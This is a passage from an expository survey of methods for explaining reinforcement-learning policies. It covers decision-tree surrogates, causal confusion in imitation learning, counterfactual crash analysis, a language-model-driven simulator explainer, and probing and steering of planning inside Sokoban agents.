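Large trees are harder for people to follow than for software. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace which tests in a VIPER tree led to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree needed 9,757 nodes to earn a return of 4,014, while the network earned 4,189. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports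 that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

A surrogate can also be smaller if it covers fewer states. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, simulate the original policy many times from the present state and group the runs into a tree. Each node is an action, and each branch is a possible course of events with its probability and expected return. The tree contains only states that the simulation reached, whereas LIME alters its one input arbitrarily and can waste much of the explanation on states that will never occur. The method needs a simulator of the environment, and users have to build a new tree when the actual run moves beyond the old one.

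### Predicting an action from its symptom

The student that repeated the last correction is an extreme case of a common problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns from this driver can learn to predict braking from the light. It makes few errors on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never gets the signal to start braking.

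For example, suppose a recording of 1,000 images contains two periods of braking, each lasting 50 images. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the 4 images where braking starts or stops, so it agrees with the driver 99.6 per cent of the time. But when the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the observation in several standard tasks. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Students given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as students without it, or never performed as well. In Pong, the students given the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in the game.

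The same thing happened in driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. Networks learned to drive in a realistic video game, some with a record of the car's past positions and some without.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (perplexity) on recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
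| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 for the networks with history, but the results are in the same direction on all three driving measures.

To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ask the expert about states where different subsets lead to different actions, or run the network with different subsets and compare the returns. They report that asking the expert this way takes far fewer questions than DAgger.

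The 2021 paper *Feedback in Imitation Learning* disputes that causality is the problem and argues that the student has too little data from the states it will reach. In the dashboard example, the images in which braking starts show that the light is not the cause, but only two in 1,000 images are of this kind. The paper accepts the causal account when something outside the record influences both what the student observes and what the expert does, because then even unlimited data wouldn't help. On either view, a low error on recordings doesn't show that the student uses the right inputs, and one has to change something to find out.

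A surrogate tree whose first test is "Is the brake light on?" can mislead its reader. The tree may be using a symptom of braking that the teacher ignores. But if the teacher learned from human recordings, it may really rely on the light, and then the tree has revealed a serious fault. The tree can match the teacher's actions on recordings in either case. Since the teacher is a network, one can run it on the same scene with the light on and off, and see whether its action changes.

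### Judging drivers by recordings

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem with much larger models, because test drives are expensive and can be dangerous. Comparing a model's predictions with a human driver's recorded actions is far cheaper. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, examined how informative this comparison is. They trained a variety of networks to predict an expert's steering from camera images in a simulated town, then let them steer on 25 trips while the expert's program controlled the speed.

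Prediction error was only weakly related to how well the networks drove. Networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could drive catastrophically.

Part of the reason is that an average ignores the order of the errors. A network that alternates between steering 0.1 too far left and 0.1 too far right makes its car wobble around the right path, while one that always steers 0.1 too far left drives its car off the road. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the errors over several steps, weighted by speed, and then taking the absolute value of the sum. At a constant speed of 1, twenty alternating errors give 0, while twenty errors to the left give 2. The best of their alternative measures correlated with driving quality over 60 per cent better than mean squared error did.

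Testing the networks on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right also helped. These images show roughly what a car would see if it had turned away from its lane, a view that recordings of good driving rarely contain.

Better measures still lose some information. The two crosswind students' errors add up to +1 and −1, so the accumulated error is the same size for both, although only one of them steers.

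*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as unclear whether current tests on recordings adequately reflect driving on the road, although such tests have helped developers make rapid progress. It proposes another measure for recorded data that requires neither high-quality perception data nor predictions of how other road users will move. Anyone distilling a policy in a simulator can simply test the student by letting it drive there.

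### Surrogates that perform well and act differently

Letting the student control the system shows whether it can do the task, but a student can perform well and still be a different policy from its teacher. Two studies from 2026 found clear differences between student and teacher.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a decision tree. They added noise to the network's actions while recording them, so the data would include recoveries. They also gave the tree a feature that combines the pole's angle with how fast it is falling. The resulting tree needs at most seven tests to choose a force, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the network did.

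The network varies its force smoothly, while the tree switches rapidly between pushing left and right. The task gives one point for every step the pole stays up, so both policies get the maximum score. On a real machine, the tree's switching could wear out the motor.

This happens because each leaf of the tree outputs a fixed force. Suppose a tree for the crosswind car has only two leaves, which change the correction by −0.3 if the car is to the right of the middle and by +0.3 otherwise. The car's offsets are then 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2, and they keep alternating between the last two values. The car stays in its lane, but its steering keeps reversing, whereas the teacher's steering settles.

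The pole study was a student project and contains an error. It reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians to either side, although an episode ends at 0.209. It also describes the 50 episodes as mathematical proof that the pole's motion stays bounded, but a finite number of tests can't prove that. Bastani and colleagues proved stability for a similar tree, but only for a small region around the upright position and for an approximation of the physics. They also found that another tree and its network both got a perfect return, although neither was stable in this sense.

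Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled simpler policies from a neural network that prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections at 14 substations. They trained these policies only on states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, then tested every controller on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

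| Controller | Same action as the network's first choice | Mean reward | Episodes lasting three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree did better than its teacher, so it can't be the same policy. The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did but earned almost the same reward, so agreement was a poor guide to performance in this task.

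Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest several reasons for the improvement. The network's training was incomplete, and it sometimes picks an inferior action at random, whereas the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The tree also trained only on states in which the choice matters. One could test the role of chance by making the network always take the action it ranks highest. But the policies also rely on different inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on how the substations were connected.

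An engineer may well prefer the tree as a controller, although it briefly pushed a line to more than 1.2 times its limit in one episode. But an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would look at the wrong inputs.

### Which measure supports which claim

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) approximate a network with a surrogate that divides the states into regions with slanted boundaries and uses a linear formula in each, so the action can vary smoothly within a region. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a surrogate with two such rules performed as well as the network. Across nine control tasks, they report the mean squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the network's, and the ratio of their returns. They note that a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a higher return, because small deviations can add up and change the course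 of events.

A tree meant to explain a network should have a ratio of returns close to 1, which is the stated aim of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. The power-grid tree's ratio of 1.23 is good for a controller but counts against the tree as a description of the network. A ratio of 1 isn't enough to show that a tree describes its network well, because the pole-balancing tree has a ratio of exactly 1 and does not.

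Each claim about a surrogate therefore needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| It predicts what the original does in recorded situations | Agreement on stored states that it wasn't trained on |
| It can do the original's job | Its return when it drives |
| It makes the original's choices wherever it goes | Agreement on the states it reaches when it drives |
| It behaves like the original over a run | Similar trajectories from the same start and under the same disturbances |
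| It uses the same inputs as the original | The same response in both when someone changes an input |

Some of these tests can also be applied to written explanations. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use sentences such as "speed is low and distance is high" to summarise when an agent takes each action. They then convert the sentences into rules, compare the rules' actions with the agent's recorded ones, and let the rules control the system. If no rule covers a state, they use the rule with the most similar condition. Running the rules would reveal whether a clear-sounding summary leaves out too much for anyone to act on it.

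Identical trajectories show only that two policies act alike under the conditions tested. For example, the crosswind car's policy and its memoryless alternative act alike in a wind of 1. The test runs therefore have to include the conditions the explanation will cover.

They should also include runs in which the original fails. In at least 22 of the power-grid episodes, the grid collapsed under the network's control but kept running for the full three weeks under the tree's, so the tree's rules can't explain those collapses.

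## Explaining why a run failed

An explanation of why a particular grid collapsed or car crashed has to start from the run in which it happened. A statistical model of many runs might show that narrow gaps make crashes more likely, but it wouldn't identify which obstacles on the track caused this crash.

### Causes that the obvious test misses

The obvious test of whether A caused a failure B is whether A is a *but-for* cause of B, meaning that both happened and B would not have happened without A. For example, if the crosswind car's lane ends 0.8 units from the middle, the wind is a but-for cause of the car leaving the lane.

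Elimelech and colleagues use two standard examples to show where this test fails. In one, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have burned it down, so neither arsonist is a but-for cause. In the other, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause either, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

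Feedback loops produce many such cases, because the system reacts to any change. If one obstacle disappears, the car takes a different path and may hit another. Similarly, deleting any one of the crosswind car's ten readings and rerunning barely changed its correction in step 10, so no single reading is a but-for cause of that correction.

*Actual causality*, a theory associated with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, handles these cases by allowing other circumstances to change during the test. Without the second match, the first one determines whether there is a fire, so each arsonist is an actual cause. Suzy's throw is also an actual cause, but Billy's is not.

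Researchers have used the theory to explain image classifiers. They black out all but a few pixels and check whether the classifier still gives the same label. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of inputs that meets two conditions:

- If only these inputs keep their original values and all the others are neutral, the outcome still happens.
- No smaller part of the set is enough to produce the outcome.

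In the forest, each match is a sufficient explanation by itself.

### Three corrections for a system in a loop

Elimelech and colleagues apply this idea to their simulated car. They neutralise an obstacle by removing it from the track and letting the car drive again. The car meets the obstacles one after another, whereas a classifier receives the whole image at once, so they make three corrections to the method.

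The search for an explanation keeps the track fixed. The track's curve, width and length affect the whole run, and they have no neutral value because the car needs a track to drive on. The obstacles' positions are also defined relative to the track, so changing the curve would move every obstacle, and any crash that followed would be a different event. The explanation therefore takes this track as given.

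The search for a cause considers only obstacles that the car observed before it crashed. In one example, the track has four obstacles and the car crashes before observing the third and fourth, so those two can't have influenced its steering. But if a rerun removes the earlier obstacles, the car might drive on and hit a later one. Without the restriction, the search could then identify an obstacle that the car had never seen as a cause of the original crash. The unseen obstacles still have to stay on the track during reruns, because they can affect the car if it gets further than it did in the original run.

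Elimelech and colleagues also require the remaining obstacles to cause the same type of crash. When they remove the second obstacle in the example, the car still crashes, but in a different way. A search that checked only for a crash would accept the remaining obstacles as an explanation of the original one. Requiring exactly the same path would be too strict, because removing any obstacle the car reacted to would change the path at least slightly, and the search could then find no useful explanation. They therefore count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. The user has to choose how to group crashes, and a different grouping could give a different explanation.

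### Searching for the responsible obstacles

The simplest search simulates every subset of the n observed obstacles and keeps the smallest one that reproduces the crash. It always finds the smallest explanation, but it needs 2ⁿ simulations.

The other search first estimates how much each obstacle matters:

1. Remove random sets of observed obstacles, run a simulation for each set, and keep the sets whose removal changed the crash.
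2. Discard any set that contains a smaller set with the same effect. Give each obstacle a *responsibility* of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it. If there is no such set, its responsibility is 0.
3. Starting with the most responsible obstacle, put obstacles back one at a time until the same crash happens.
4. As an optional last step, try every subset of these obstacles and keep the smallest that works.

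In the forest, one has to remove both matches to prevent the fire, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the searches on 32 simulated crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows medians, with 200 random samples for the guided search. "Minimised" means the search included the last step.

| Obstacles on the track | Smallest explanation | Simulations, exhaustive | Simulations, guided and minimised | Explanation size, guided only | Simulations, guided only |
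|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 | 5 | 205 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 | 6 | 206 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 | 7 | 207 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 | 7.5 | 207 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, and the guided search with minimisation found an explanation of the smallest possible size in every case. It needed fewer simulations than exhaustive search at 12 and 15 obstacles but more at 6 and 9, although Elimelech and colleagues conclude that it needs less effort. Reducing the sample to 100 doesn't reliably help. At 15 obstacles, the poorer ranking left a larger set of obstacles to minimise, and the median rose to 1,261 simulations, more than for exhaustive search.

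The medians also hide a large spread. The number of simulations in an exhaustive search is always a power of two, so the median of 1,152 over the eight crashes with 15 obstacles must be the average of 256 and 2,048. Exhaustive search therefore needed at most 256 simulations in four of these crashes, not many more than the 200 that the guided search uses for sampling alone, and at least 2,048 in the other four. The number depends on how many obstacles the car saw before it crashed, which one can check before choosing a search.

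A sufficient explanation identifies obstacles that are enough to cause the crash, but removing them might not have prevented it. In the forest example, the search would return one match, but the trees would have burned even without it. Elimelech and colleagues also plan to look for necessary explanations, the smallest sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the failure. They recommend sufficient explanations for locating dangerous parts of a track and for generating new test cases, since two or three obstacles that reliably cause a crash are easy to place elsewhere.

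The explanation also leaves out the order of events and the controller's part in them. If it lists two obstacles, a reader can't tell whether any driver would have hit them or a better network would have easily avoided them.

### Rerunning a failure with the same luck

Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same obstacles always lead to the same run. With random wind or unpredictable drivers, a rerun may end differently by chance alone.

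Suppose the crosswind car's lane ends 1.1 units from the middle, and a gust raises the wind from 1 to 2 in step 3. The car steers at −0.75 in step 2, as before. In step 3 it is −0.75 + 2 = 1.25 units to the right, so it leaves the lane. A new simulation with a wind of 1 can't show whether steering at −1 in step 2 would have kept the car in its lane, because without the gust it would have stayed there even when steering at −0.75.

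A *counterfactual* rerun keeps the luck of the actual run:

1. Work out the disturbance from the record: d(3) = y(3) − u(2) = 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.
2. Change the action: u(2) = −1.
3. Rerun with the same disturbance: y(3) = −1 + 2 = 1.

The car would have stayed in its lane, but this doesn't mean the policy made a mistake, because it had no way of predicting the gust. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that even an optimal policy's actions can be wrong in hindsight.

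The first step was easy because the wind is simply added to the offset. In general, one needs a *structural causal model*, in which a fixed function g gives the next state from the present state, the action and a noise term U. When states are categories, such as "on the road" and "in the ditch", several functions g can give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with a small numerical example. Their numbers could describe a car on ice:

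| Result | Probability if the car brakes | Probability if it steers |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | 25% | 0% |
| Hits the barrier | 25% | 25% |
| Ends up in the ditch | 30% | 25% |
| Stays on the road | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the car braked and hit the barrier. Would it have stayed on the road if it had steered?

One possible mechanism draws a random number U between 0 and 1. It divides this range into one segment per outcome, in the order of the table, and each segment is as long as that outcome's probability. The segment containing U determines the result. Since the car hit the barrier, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the car had steered, that part of the range would have belonged to the ditch, so the car would certainly have ended up there. If the ditch and the road swap places in the order, the probabilities stay the same and U was still between 0.25 and 0.5, but the car would certainly have stayed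 on the road if it had steered.

No amount of data can show which mechanism is right. Each moment happens once, with one action, so we can't observe what would have happened with the same noise and the other action. Even a million trials of braking and a million of steering would only make our estimates of the table's two columns more precise.

One therefore has to make an assumption. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. Let p be the probabilities under the actual action and p′ those under the alternative. If result i happened, then result j can't replace it when

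p′(i) / p(i) ≥ p′(j) / p(j)

In the example, steering leaves the chance of hitting the barrier unchanged and makes the ditch less likely, so a car that hit the barrier could not have ended up in the ditch instead. Oberst and Sontag then choose a model that satisfies this condition, the *Gumbel-max* model. It gives each result j a random number g(j) from a bell-like distribution named after Gumbel, and the result with the highest value of

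log p(j) + g(j)

is the one that happens. The counterfactual rerun keeps the values of g that fit the actual result and replaces p with p′. For the car on ice, this gives a 77 per cent chance that it would still have hit the barrier and a 23 per cent chance that it would have stayed on the road. The three mechanisms fit all possible data equally well and give three different answers. Oberst and Sontag prefer theirs because it matches common intuitions about causes, and they acknowledge that data can't confirm it.

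### Finding the few actions that mattered

The examples so far changed an action that someone had chosen in advance. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate transition probabilities P that take account of what happened at each step of the run. If h(s, r, c) is the highest average reward obtainable from state s in the last r steps with c changes left, it is the larger of two quantities:

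keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r−1, c)

take the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r−1, c−1)

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. It produces a policy rather than a single list of changes, because the record usually doesn't determine the noise completely, and the best later change depends on how the rerun develops.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to the therapy records of 73 patients with depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of a weekly session, which the therapist chose from 11 options. For most patients, the best alternative would have improved the outcome only slightly, but for 20 per cent the improvement would have been more than 3 per cent. For one patient, changing up to three sessions would have improved the outcome by an average of 9.5 per cent. The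 changes would have replaced some sessions on changing thought patterns with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because it is hard to work on thought patterns while symptoms are severe.

This is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion of one patient's results. The model also includes only the severity score, so if a therapist chose a theme because of something else about the patient, the model could attribute that factor's effect to the theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues say the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the structural causal model, and they recommend trying others.

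### Summarising thousands of perturbed runs

An engineer may want to know why a policy tends to fail, not only why one run did. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random push to each action before the simulator carries it out:

executed action = a(t) + δ(t)

The policy then reacts to the consequences, so the return of the run includes any recovery. They condense all the states and actions of a run into a single number Z, and all the pushes into another. Z has a readable form:

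Z = Σ over variables j and steps t of w( j, t, value of j at step t )

where w is a smooth curve learned for each variable and step. Plotting these curves as a heat map shows which values at which times go with success. A simple linear model then predicts the return from Z. Training adjusts everything so that this small model responds to pushes in the same way as the full simulation. Kekić and colleagues call the result a *causal reduction*.

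The method was tested on a pendulum that a policy has to swing up and hold upright. The task is symmetrical, but one policy earned more reward when it started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. Comparing the average rewards for the two starting sides confirmed the bias. A second policy often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it through a full turn to recover. The reduction indicated that pushing harder in one direction near the end of the run would help, and the recorded runs showed that a push in that direction was needed to stop the pendulum tipping.

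The method also analysed a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The arm tended to earn high rewards when it swung back before the ball arrived and then forward, and low rewards when it swung forward too early. Balls that bounced close to the net or travelled towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return. In a plot of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side, which supported the findings about the ball.

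The finding about the early swing needs more caution. Kekić and colleagues pushed the robot's actions but did not set the arm's position directly, so an early swing could partly be a reaction to a difficult ball. Delaying the swing for the same ball could test this.

They prove that an exact reduction is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, if noise and pushes are added to the variables and the pushes cover every possible value. In practice, they used a finite number of fairly small pushes to avoid disrupting the policy. They suspect that many different reductions can fit equally well if the pushes cover only part of the range. The method found the correct reduction on ten artificial systems with known answers.

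It also needs a lot of simulation. For each pendulum policy, Kekić and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each of 100,000 patterns of pushes. At 200 steps per episode, that is 2 billion steps, while training the policy took 1 million. Collecting the table-tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor time.

### Letting a language model choose the questions

The methods above search systematically or at random. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model decide which reruns to try. Their system, AXIS, explains why a vehicle in traffic acted as it did. The language model receives a description of the scene and can send four commands to a simulator:

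- *add* puts another vehicle on the road.
- *remove* takes one away from the start.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle carry out a particular manoeuvre at a particular time.
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing.

The simulator returns the new course of events as text, together with the vehicle's rewards. The language model then writes a provisional explanation and the next question. This repeats for up to ten rounds before the model writes a final answer.

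In one scenario, a car cuts in front of a second car and slows down to turn right, and the second car changes to the left lane. When the language model removes the first car in the simulator, the second car stays in its lane, so the first car is a but-for cause of the lane change. When the language model makes the second car stay in its lane, it drives more slowly and less safely, which shows what it gained by changing lanes. GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the first car had moved ahead and created space when it didn't have the simulator, but with the simulator it explained that the lane change avoided a conflict and let the second car keep its speed.

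Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Newer models have since overtaken all five. To evaluate the explanations, another language model rated their correctness from 1 to 5 and used them to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from a list.

| Language model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goals predicted, alone → AXIS | Next actions predicted, alone → AXIS |
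|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness improved for all five models, but the comparison gave AXIS an advantage. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the table reports the one the judge rated highest for correctness and quality, whereas a model on its own had only one attempt. The standard errors are also large, around 0.3 for correctness and 10 percentage points for prediction accuracy. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of next actions, so some explanations made its predictions worse.

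AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The language models never tested a case where a vehicle broke the rules, apparently because they assumed that everyone drives sensibly. They also either overlooked hidden vehicles or treated all other vehicles as hidden. This is a serious weakness for explaining failures, because accidents often involve a driver who did something foolish or a vehicle that nobody saw.

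### When the simulator is wrong

All these explanations depend on a model of the environment, because they describe what would have happened in runs that never took place. A model can reproduce the original run and still be wrong. In the gust example, suppose we don't know P, the car's real response to steering, and try three values. For each, we infer the wind in step 3 from d(3) = y(3) − P u(2), and then rerun step 3 with u(2) = −1.

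| Assumed response P | Inferred wind in step 3 | Recorded offset | Offset with the stronger correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.2, outside the lane |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1, inside the lane |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75, inside the lane |

All three models reproduce the recorded offset exactly, because the inferred wind compensates for each model's error, but their predictions differ on whether stronger steering would have kept the car in its lane.

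Oberst and Sontag show how missing data can make a dangerous policy look good. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, then deleted the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records. They used the remaining data to learn a model of the disease and a new treatment policy. The new policy looked better than the original treatment in counterfactual reruns in the learned model and under two standard evaluation methods, but it was worse in the full simulator.

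About 10 per cent of the patients had died but, according to the learned model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One of them had dangerously low glucose when the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model had no glucose variable. In its data, patients usually went home if treatment stopped when their other vital signs were normal, so it predicted a quick recovery.

Oberst and Sontag respond by using the reruns to select cases for experts to review. A doctor who looked up this patient's chart would see the glucose level and realise the prediction was wrong. This works if the missing information exists somewhere and the expert knows to look for it.

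Gyevnár and colleagues reply that one can learn a simulator from data or, if there are no data, build one with planning algorithms. Their simulator uses planning algorithms to drive the other vehicles, so removing a car shows how these planners would react, and people may react differently. A simulator learned from data can have the same gap as the sepsis model, and if the data come from a feedback loop, they can also give a biased estimate of how the environment responds.

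The problem doesn't arise in the experiments of Elimelech and colleagues, because the crashes happened in the same simulator as the reruns. Engineers who test a car in simulation before releasing it can also trust the explanation of a simulated crash. For a crash on a real road, they would first have to reconstruct the scene and determine which obstacles the car had observed. The simulator provides this information for simulated crashes.

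Engineers can also test some of the conclusions on the real machine. They could start the pendulum from each side to check the clockwise bias, or put the two or three obstacles from an explanation on a test track and see whether the car hits the same one. They can't repeat the original gust with a different steering correction, so any conclusion about what that correction would have done will always depend on the model.

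## Changing a network's internals while the loop runs

An engineer who has the trained network can change something inside it and let it control the system again, even though outside conditions such as a gust of wind can't be repeated. Researchers have done this with game-playing agents and robots to find out which concepts a policy represents and whether those concepts affect its actions.

### Reading a concept and changing it

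At every step, each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to predict a concept from these numbers. A linear probe gives each possible value k of the concept a score,

score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of activations and w(k) is a list of weights. It predicts the value with the highest score.

Researchers change a concept with *activation steering*, which adds a list such as w(k) to the activations or holds some of them at a new value. In an *ablation*, they remove part of the activity, for instance by setting it to zero.

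Single neurons are often hard to interpret because a policy represents more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes several. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, so that each quantity can have its own entry. To test whether the policy uses an entry, one holds that entry at a large value while the policy runs.

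Such tests are necessary because an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. If a neuron copied a wind gauge's reading but had no outgoing connections, a probe could recover the reading perfectly, but removing the neuron would not affect the network's output.

In a feedback loop, a probe can also succeed because the policy controls the system well. Once the crosswind car settles, its remembered correction is close to −d, so a probe could read the wind d from it even though the policy contains no estimate of the wind. If the car responded twice as strongly to steering, the correction would settle at −0.5 in a wind of 1, and the same probe would give a wind of 0.5.

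### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

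They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes used only the 32 numbers for that square and did far better than probes that used the picture of the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

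To find out whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally chooses the short one. They changed the activations of selected squares to

g′ = g + w(k)

using the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

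| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for random weights varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random changes also often diverted the agent. The trained weights were much more reliable. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a new plan along the long route after a few steps, which suggests that the agent had replanned.

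These levels were easy and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult levels. They raised a probe's score to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change to the activations h:

h′ = h + max(0, α − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

They then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. The accuracy column is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

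| Concept | Probe accuracy (out of 100) | Behaviour changed | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, a change to a box's direction counts as a success if any of the alternative directions worked, because the agent refuses to push boxes into positions where they would obviously get stuck. The probe for the next box was nearly as accurate as the one for box direction, but changing what it read affected the agent's behaviour about a ninth as often.

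The low figure for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the 90 per cent or more in the hand-made levels. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*: the agent's planned path affects its moves only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and in the hand-made levels it was still walking towards the boxes.

The 2025 study also found that many of the stored numbers can be read without a probe. A *channel* is one of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3 per cent of cases. Changing the channels that hold the next action did so in about 99 per cent, but this is to be expected of channels so close to the output.

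Taufeeque and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the network stores its plan in these channels. At each step, they erased a channel's previous value and let the network recompute it from the observation, so the channel could carry information within a step but not between steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced the share by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 channels that don't hold paths.

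They also identified the weights that extend a path from one square to the next. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when they multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. This strongly supports their account of the network, because a change based on it worked in a situation outside the network's training.

The agent may not keep a plan imposed on it. Bush and colleagues had to repeat the change to the short route at every step. In the 2024 study, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a worse plan, the agent usually formed and followed a better one. A researcher who changed the plan once and checked only whether the agent solved the level might conclude that the plan had no influence.

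### A push that the loop cancels

The crosswind car shows how feedback can hide an intervention completely. Suppose we add a constant push b to its steering, after the policy has calculated its correction u:

y(t) = u(t−1) + b + d

u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.5 y(t)

Substituting one equation into the other gives y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t), exactly as without the push. The offset still tends to 0, which is possible only if u tends to −(d + b). For a car that has already settled in a wind of 1, a push of 0.5 has these effects:

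| Steps after the push begins | Offset y | Policy's output u | Steering carried out, u + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.375 | −0.875 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −1.4375 | −0.9375 |
| later | tends to 0 | tends to −1.5 | tends to −1 |

An engineer who recorded only the car's final position would find no effect, even though the policy's output had changed by the full size of the push.

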